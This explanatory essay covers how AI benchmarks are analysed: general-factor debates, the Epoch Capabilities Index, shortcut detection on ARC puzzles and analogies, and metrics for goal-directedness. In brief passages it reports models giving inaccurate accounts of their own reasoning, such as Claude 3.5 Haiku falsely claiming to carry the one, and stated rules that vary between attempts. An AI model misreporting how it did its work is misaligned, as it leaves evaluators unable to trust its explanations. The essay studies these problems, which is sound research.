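| Rival | What Kearns compared (lower is better) | Structured model | Rival's result |
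|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis with the same S-shaped curve but without size | Misfit to the data (RMSEA) | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| The same | Misfit with a penalty for complexity (AIC) | 218,743 | 222,038 |
| Observational scaling laws | Average squared error on the hidden task | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | Average squared error on the hidden task | 1.16 | 3.56 |

Factor analysis that ignores model size fitted slightly better in absolute terms, but the structured model did better on measures that penalise complexity. The structured model predicted better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events.

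The structured model produced three main factors instead of one dominant factor. The first mostly affected performance on simple counting and formulas, the second affected performance on sarcasm and some kinds of reasoning, and the third affected performance on tasks with many steps and appeared mainly in the largest models. Kearns took this as evidence that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. But the version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

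Correcting for model size could also remove part of what we want to measure, because making a model larger might give it more of a real general ability. Similarly, children's vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, and comparing only children of the same age would remove much of the correlation between the two, even though ten-year-olds really are more able than five-year-olds.

Many slight variants of one popular model could also have strongly influenced Kearns's correlations, because Kearns removed only models with missing results. Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, removed thousands of redundant models from an earlier version of the leaderboard.

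### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Comparing models over several years is difficult because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to 100% on old ones. Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and they deal with it using item response theory. A common version gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly as

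p = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the person's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the slope, or how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.
- c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies this formula without the guessing term to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × (150 − 145.4))), or 59%, on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

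Two benchmarks can be put on the same scale if at least one model has been tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second is 20 points harder. If an older model scores 50% on the first and a newer one scores 50% on the second, the newer model is 20 points ahead, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

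Epoch sets the size of a point by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and these two values fix the scale for every other score. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares this with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

The index grew out of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The paper summarized these scores with 255 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, these numbers accounted on average for about 71% of the variation. That is a lot of compression, so by Dennett's standard there is a real pattern in the scores. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single scale from the start,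 which they accept is a simplification, so the index can't show that models have only one ability.

The index's errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension dominates the data and jokingly calls the remaining variation "Claudiness".

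Release dates can inflate these correlations, just as model size can. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a data set that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5 will show high correlations even if models from the same year have quite different strengths.

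### Do tests of reasoning and knowledge measure different things?

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, models' rankings on two reasoning benchmarks should be more similar than their rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues checked this with their 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. On the rest, rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often as similar as rankings on two benchmarks of the same ability. Summarisation was the only ability they tested that was distinct from the others.

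They found the same for individual questions. They hid a fifth of the results for each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, first from one ability per model and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

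Safety benchmarks agreed less than capability benchmarks did. Model rankings on two tests of bias, or on two tests of refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, which lowered their scores on tests that penalize such refusals. Benchmark scores don't automatically rise together, so the agreement among capability tests needs an explanation.

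Desai and colleagues don't provide one. They did not correct for general ability, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in size could be part of the reason. Their results held for models released before and after October 2024, so a wide spread of release dates is a less likely explanation. The results do show that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, because the score may instead reflect whatever makes models good at most capability tests.

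### What Hardt thinks benchmarks can establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the case against them, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but also asks why they have driven so much progress. According to daily.dev's summary of the book's preface, also titled *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's answer is that their real scientific product is the ranking of models, not the scores.

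Rankings can be correct even when scores are misleading. If an examiner marks every paper ten points too harshly, all the scores are wrong but the best student still comes first. On this account, a benchmark can establish that one model is better than another at a kind of task, even if a score of 80% does not show that the model will succeed at 80% of such tasks at work.

Even rankings are less reliable for LLMs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, warns on its page about the book that we don't know how much each model has been trained for a test, and that this can distort comparisons. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain a lot of noise, so it is often unclear whether a difference in rank is real.

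Rankings from several benchmarks can also be hard to combine, a problem Hardt connects to the theory of voting. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B on two benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. This could not happen if a single ability determined every score, because all three benchmarks would give the same order. How often real benchmarks disagree like this is one measure of how inaccurate the single-factor picture is.

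### Uneven profiles

A single factor explains benchmark scores worst when we compare models with people. Under the ECI formula, whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. But most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, and a single capability scale can't explain both patterns.

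The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore extended the index in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which gives each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one. It predicted hidden scores much better than a single scale did. As of late August 2026, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | How the best models compared |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group, including committees of experts |
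| Long tasks using tools | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

These profiles are uncertain. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and without extra assumptions their method gave different sets of abilities on different runs. They had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles. The data provide stronger support for the claim that models' abilities are uneven than for this list of four abilities.

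The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* goes further and argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. That seems too strong, given how well models' scores on one benchmark predict their scores on others. But scores can correlate highly even when each model's abilities are very uneven. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on exams and 10, 20 and 30 on puzzles, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is far better at exams. We can use the correlation to predict which model will do better on the puzzles, but not whether a model with an excellent exam score will be any good at them.

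### How to tell a general ability from a by-product

One way to test whether scale and training explain the correlations is to see if they disappear among models of the same size and age that were trained on similar data. Kearns corrected only for the number of parameters, and models with the same number may have been trained very differently. Even if the correlations did disappear, scale could still produce a general ability. Comparing closely matched models can't rule that out, just as comparing children of the same age can't rule out that children become more able as they grow. Outsiders also can't match the leading models on training data, because they can't see it.

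Experiments on training would be more informative. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations of why scores rise together. AI companies may improve each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for all of them, or there may be an underlying ability similar to IQ. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on new mathematics problems and another on an equal amount of unrelated material. The first copy should improve only in mathematics if companies improve each subject separately, but also in planning or law if training builds a general ability. The tests would need different answer formats, so that the model couldn't improve just by learning how to format its answers.

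Tests far from the training data can provide similar evidence without a developer's help. Epoch tests models on puzzles from a game that it keeps secret, and models have improved at these puzzles even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. Models also do nearly as well on a benchmark of large programming projects when they have to use less common programming languages. Both results are hard to explain if companies only improve models in one subject at a time.

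In another of Epoch's benchmarks, models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, they played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice. A person with high general ability would normally get better at such a game. This kind of learning is part of what we mean by general intelligence in people, but it doesn't yet seem to be part of whatever models' scores have in common.

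## Do correct answers show the intended reasoning?

A model can do well on many tests of reasoning without reasoning as the test makers intended. It may have memorised the answers, or found some accidental feature of the questions that points to the right answers. An essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because rulers appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Researchers can often discover such shortcuts without looking inside a system by changing the questions and seeing whether the answers are still right, a method psychologists have used to study animals for more than a century.

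### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards. Some people suspected his trainer of secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. An investigation that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 talk.

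The psychologist Oscar Pfungst tested another explanation, that Hans was reading the face of whoever asked the question.

| Situation | Prediction if Hans could do arithmetic | Prediction if Hans read faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner knows the answer and Hans can see their face | Right | Right | Right |
| Questioner doesn't know the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

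Pfungst concluded in 1907 that the horse Hans couldn't do arithmetic. Hans was noticing tiny changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping, and he noticed them even when Pfungst tried to suppress them. Asking Hans thousands more sums in the ordinary way would not have revealed this, because he would have got them right under either explanation.

### Learning from research on animals and infants

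Mitchell thinks AI researchers should work more like psychologists who study animals and infants. They should ask how else a system could have produced its answers, run experiments to distinguish between the possible explanations, and vary the questions in ways that wouldn't trouble anyone who had the ability being tested. They should also study errors. For example, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was unlikely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This suggests that its training to predict text still affected how it solved problems.

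Finding the right alternative explanation can take years. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape helped by pushing it up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, so the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scene with the helper. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that exchanges like this are rare in AI research.

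### The ARC puzzles

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the colours, but researchers usually give models a table of digits, in which 1 stands for blue, 2 for red and so on.

ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles of the same kind, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". In one of them, the answer is whichever colour is in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right but stated a different rule, which was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest (or the only one). These invented inputs show how the two rules can agree for a while:

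| Input | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 4 6 7 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 9 7 | 9 | 7 |

If the first two rows were the examples and the third was the test, Claude's rule would pass. It fails on the fourth row because the puzzle doesn't depend on which digit is larger. Someone looking at the colours wouldn't think of such a rule, since colours have no numerical order.

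### The rules that models stated

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three prominent 2025 models and asked for the finished grid and the rule. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. They called a rule "intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the examples but missed the concept, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples.

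| Solver | Grids that were right | Intended rule, among right grids | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

People gave the intended rule 91% of the time if we leave out the missing and unclear rules, so Mitchell sums up the result as about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The true figure for people could be anywhere from 74% to 93%, depending on what the unclassified rules would have been, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is still striking that o3 gave unintended rules for a fifth of its right answers, compared with about 3% for people.

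People could also avoid rules about digits more easily because they saw pictures. Beger and colleagues accept that people working from digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and Beger and colleagues argue that their results show the scores alone can't establish that.

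### How far to trust a stated rule

A model's account of its own method may be wrong. Beger and colleagues think the stated rules are a reasonable guide because the models' grids nearly always followed from them. When the input was given as digits, the grid matched the stated rule in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, counting both right and wrong answers.

The wrong answers are the more useful part of this evidence. If a model states a mistaken rule and then makes the mistake that rule predicts, the rule probably influenced the answer. A right answer that matches the stated rule is much weaker evidence, because many rules lead to the same answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Checking its answer against that method would not have exposed the false claim, because carrying the one also gives 95.

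The rules also varied between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt, not about a fixed method the model uses for that puzzle.

### ARC scores in late 2026

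The models in the ConceptARC study are now old. ARC Prize's *Results*, a ranking by the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, gives these scores for models released in November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles than the original ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to R&D World, every leading model ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1% on these games. By September, GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one set-up the model needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The model also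 invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize does not call this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Accidental patterns in the digits are unlikely to explain success at games like these, since a player who misunderstood the rules would waste many moves. But the scores don't measure how often the newest models would state the intended rule for a ConceptARC puzzle.

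Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which doesn't change the underlying puzzles. In two runs on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. So it relied partly on the digits but could still solve most of the puzzles without them. The symbols may also have been harder for the model to read.

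### Analogies with an altered alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on several kinds of analogy problem, including this one. But a model could rely on having seen the alphabet in order many times. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) therefore tested GPT-3 on problems with an invented alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) describes a larger study with 263 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

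For example, if e and m swap places in the alphabet, a b c d changes to a b c m, so i j k l should change to i j k e. Lewis and Mitchell moved up to 20 letters, or used an "alphabet" of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with any alphabet.

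Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models might understand the analogy but be bad at counting. To find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to locate a letter in a list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the letters' positions and then did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, but this is easier to do on its own than in the middle of a problem.

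Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with one entry missing, which the solver had to fill in by finding the pattern. With the gap in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 dropped to 48% while people got 77%. Counting doesn't easily explain this drop. GPT-4 could locate the gap in a simple grid, so it seems to have relied on the gap being in its usual place. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score or people's, so GPT-4 did not depend on every familiar feature of these problems.

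Lewis and Mitchell tested models from 2022 and 2023, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. Their results are good evidence that a model can match people on the standard version of a test and fall well behind on a variant, but not that current models would.

### Judging news sites

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that models and people can reach the same verdict by different processes. They relied on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), in which six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged whether 2,286 news sites were reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard's professional raters on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but some wrongly judged about a third of the reliable sites to be unreliable.

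In one control experiment, Loru and colleagues gave models a site's web address but none of its text. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Like hiding the questioner's face from Hans, removing the text shows what the answers depend on. Most of the models' success didn't require reading the page, so they were probably using what they had learned in training about each site's reputation. A person might also judge a famous newspaper by its name, so a correct judgment wouldn't show that they had examined the articles.

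Loru and colleagues then asked 50 people without special training and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash to rank criteria for judging a site. Both usually put factual accuracy first. The Gemini system gave more weight than people did to whether a site disclosed its owners, and less to manipulative language and professional writing.

This comparison supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument less than it seems to. The models' verdicts often matched those of the professional raters, but Loru and colleagues compared the models' criteria with those of untrained people, whose verdicts often differed from the models'. Gemini, for example, rejected 77% of the sites that these people considered reliable. Its concern with ownership also resembles professional practice. To show that two groups reach the same verdicts by different criteria, researchers would have to compare both the verdicts and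 the criteria of the same two groups.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Performance can overstate competence, as when Hans tapped out the right number. It can also understate competence when a task requires an unrelated ability. Infants under about nine months didn't search for hidden objects, so Jean Piaget thought they didn't know the objects still existed. Later psychologists suggested that the infants knew this but forgot to search or couldn't coordinate the movements.

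Mitchell describes a similar result for AI from a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can check whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". Several fairly small models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by this measure, but they did badly when the researchers asked them to judge the sentences, a task that takes more than knowing the grammar.

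On ConceptARC, accuracy could overstate or understate how often models found the intended rule. When Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as digits, o3 often got the right grid from an unintended rule. When they used pictures instead, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the right grid for only 29%, and Gemini gave the intended rule for 24% and the right grid for 6%. The models often misread the size of the grid, so they could find the intended rule and still get the grid wrong.

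Researchers can test whether an unrelated demand lowers a model's score by removing that demand, but they have to decide which demands are unrelated to the ability they want to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. If we want to know whether Astra can work out a new game, the 99.9% is the better guide. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed with only its own notes, and on that view deciding what to write down is part of the ability being measured.

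### Can a non-human method be intelligent?

People take shortcuts too. Webb and colleagues point out that 39% of people's errors in an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 46% of GPT-4's errors in Webb and colleagues' own study. An unintended method is only one that the puzzle's designer didn't have in mind. It can be intelligent without being human, as Block allowed for his Martians.

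Some of the unintended rules support this reply. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini looked for empty cells connected to the edge of the grid and treated whatever bordered them as outside. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the real concept, but "you can get there from the edge without crossing a wall" is a good definition of "outside", and it works for shapes of any size or colour. By contrast, for a puzzle about a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This rule worked in every test of that puzzle but would fail if the bottom shape were a solid square.

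Neither rule is the one most people would give, but Gemini's is far more general. Beger and colleagues have good reason to care about human concepts, because people work more easily with a system that shares them. But how widely a system's method works matters more for deciding whether the system is intelligent.

### Testing the method on new cases

If a stated rule describes how a model solves a puzzle, it should predict where the model will succeed and fail. Beger and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, because the test grid is a new case that wasn't among the examples. We can calculate how often each kind of rule went with a right grid:

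| Model | Right grid when the rule was intended | Right grid when the rule was unintended |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

With o3, for example, about 264 of 275 intended rules accompanied correct grids, compared with about 76 of 137 unintended ones. So the rules differed in more than wording. But the models may have found the intended rule mainly in easier puzzles, and a better experiment would use many test grids for each puzzle.

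Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, both figures would have been 63%. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. The actual 23% lies between these two values, which suggests that the model often had a rule that worked for some grids and not others. It may also have known the right rule but made slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Qwen3.5-27B is much smaller than the leading models, so these results are weak evidence about them.

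Neither study chose test grids to separate the intended rule from the one a model had stated. In the puzzle about the middle colour, the input 5 9 7 would separate them. A model that follows Claude's rule will answer 7, while a model that answers 9 is probably using the position of the colours, whatever rule it states. Researchers could record both predictions in advance, repeat the test with many such inputs, and give people the same digits. They should also include inputs on which the rules agree, to see how often the model fails for other reasons. No number of tests can rule out every shortcut, but a method that still works after the colours, sizes and layout have all changed can't depend on any of them.

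## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Changing a puzzle can show how a model found its answer, but not whether it was trying to achieve anything. To find that out, researchers try to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome.

### What counts as agency

Researchers look for more than goal-directedness in an agent. Lassiter and Bent list four scales for autonomy alone, including one by Feng and co-authors that ranks an agent by how much it leaves for the user to do. Lassiter and Bent also list a test that scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities. Chiappetta and Mahari, who developed the test, drew on American case law and philosophical writing about intent.

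| Quality | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Feng) | The user plans the work and approves each action | The user can only watch |
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps its goals in many different contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Compares the likely results of several courses of action |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Keeps starting plans of its own |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks immediately | Keeps going despite strong interference |
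| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Reasons consistently across contexts |

A system can score high on one of these scales and low on another. An AI agent that works all day on one instruction may score high on temporal commitment but very low on volition, because it did nothing until someone prompted it. Feng and co-authors also argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer could make a very capable model ask for permission before every step.

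METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, but completing long tasks doesn't show that a system has goals of its own. The user chooses the goal and writes it in the prompt. The persistence may come from the surrounding software, which can keep prompting the model until the task is done. Success also depends on ability, so a weak model may fail even when it applies all its ability to the goal, and a strong model may succeed without doing so.

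### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

score = the average of log₂ q − log₂ (1/n), added up over all the system's choices

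- n is the number of options, so 1/n is the probability that random choice gives to each.
- q is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system actually chose.

The prediction allows for a system that pursues its goal imperfectly. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does.

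The main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse heads for the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.9. This prediction beats random guessing by log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.85 bits, when the mouse heads for the cheese, and does worse than guessing by 2.32 bits when it doesn't. Its average advantage over guessing is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

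| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

The paper uses natural logarithms, which make every score about 0.69 times as large as it would be with base-2 logarithms. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the top score, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

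The maximum score rises with the number of choices. Ten choices between two options allow up to 10 bits, so comparing raw scores from tasks of different lengths would be misleading.

Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to test as possible goals. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing that. It would therefore be pointless to measure how strongly an LLM aims to produce the text it produces. If the system is pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

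A high score also doesn't show that a system wants something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a goal only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the goal. If the mouse can get the cheese only by standing on a certain square, it will score at least as high for standing there as for getting the cheese.

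### Separating unwillingness from inability

MacDermott and colleagues' score is low for a mouse that doesn't want cheese, but also for one that wants it and can't smell it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

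goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and that a model's towers average 16.2 cm. If its measuring skills would have allowed 16.8 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. If it measures so poorly that 16.2 cm was the best it could do, it scores 1. (These numbers are invented.)

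To estimate the models' abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it always worked as carefully as it did in these tests. The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, to build those towers despite random errors and distracting Wikipedia passages, and to do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

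Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any.

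GPT-4o's results show how the measure differs from performance. The model was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. It therefore scored lower for goal-directedness than models that had done about as well on the combined task with less skill at building.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

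A low score could still reflect an inability to combine skills. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, and that longer inputs didn't explain the drop in performance. But in the three tasks with two towers, they had to remind the models that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead of lacking one. The study measured only how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether they had any others.

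### Missing cheese, vague goals and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Wandering at random is as good a search as any other there, so a mouse that wanders might seem to have the goal of finding cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues' formula avoids this result because it gives a score of zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty grid, so a mouse that loves cheese and one that doesn't care get the same score. But a zero here only means that the grid provides no evidence. Putting both mice in a grid with cheese would distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score in the empty grid because it divides zero by zero,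 and that seems right too.

Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may just want to keep other mice from eating the cheddar. Researchers can separate some of these goals by replacing the cheddar with bread or removing the other mice. But two goals that lead to the same choices in every test will get the same score, and researchers can always describe a goal more finely than anyone has tested.

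An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same problem. They rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any square in a target region, then enlarged the region. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that success was deliberate. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

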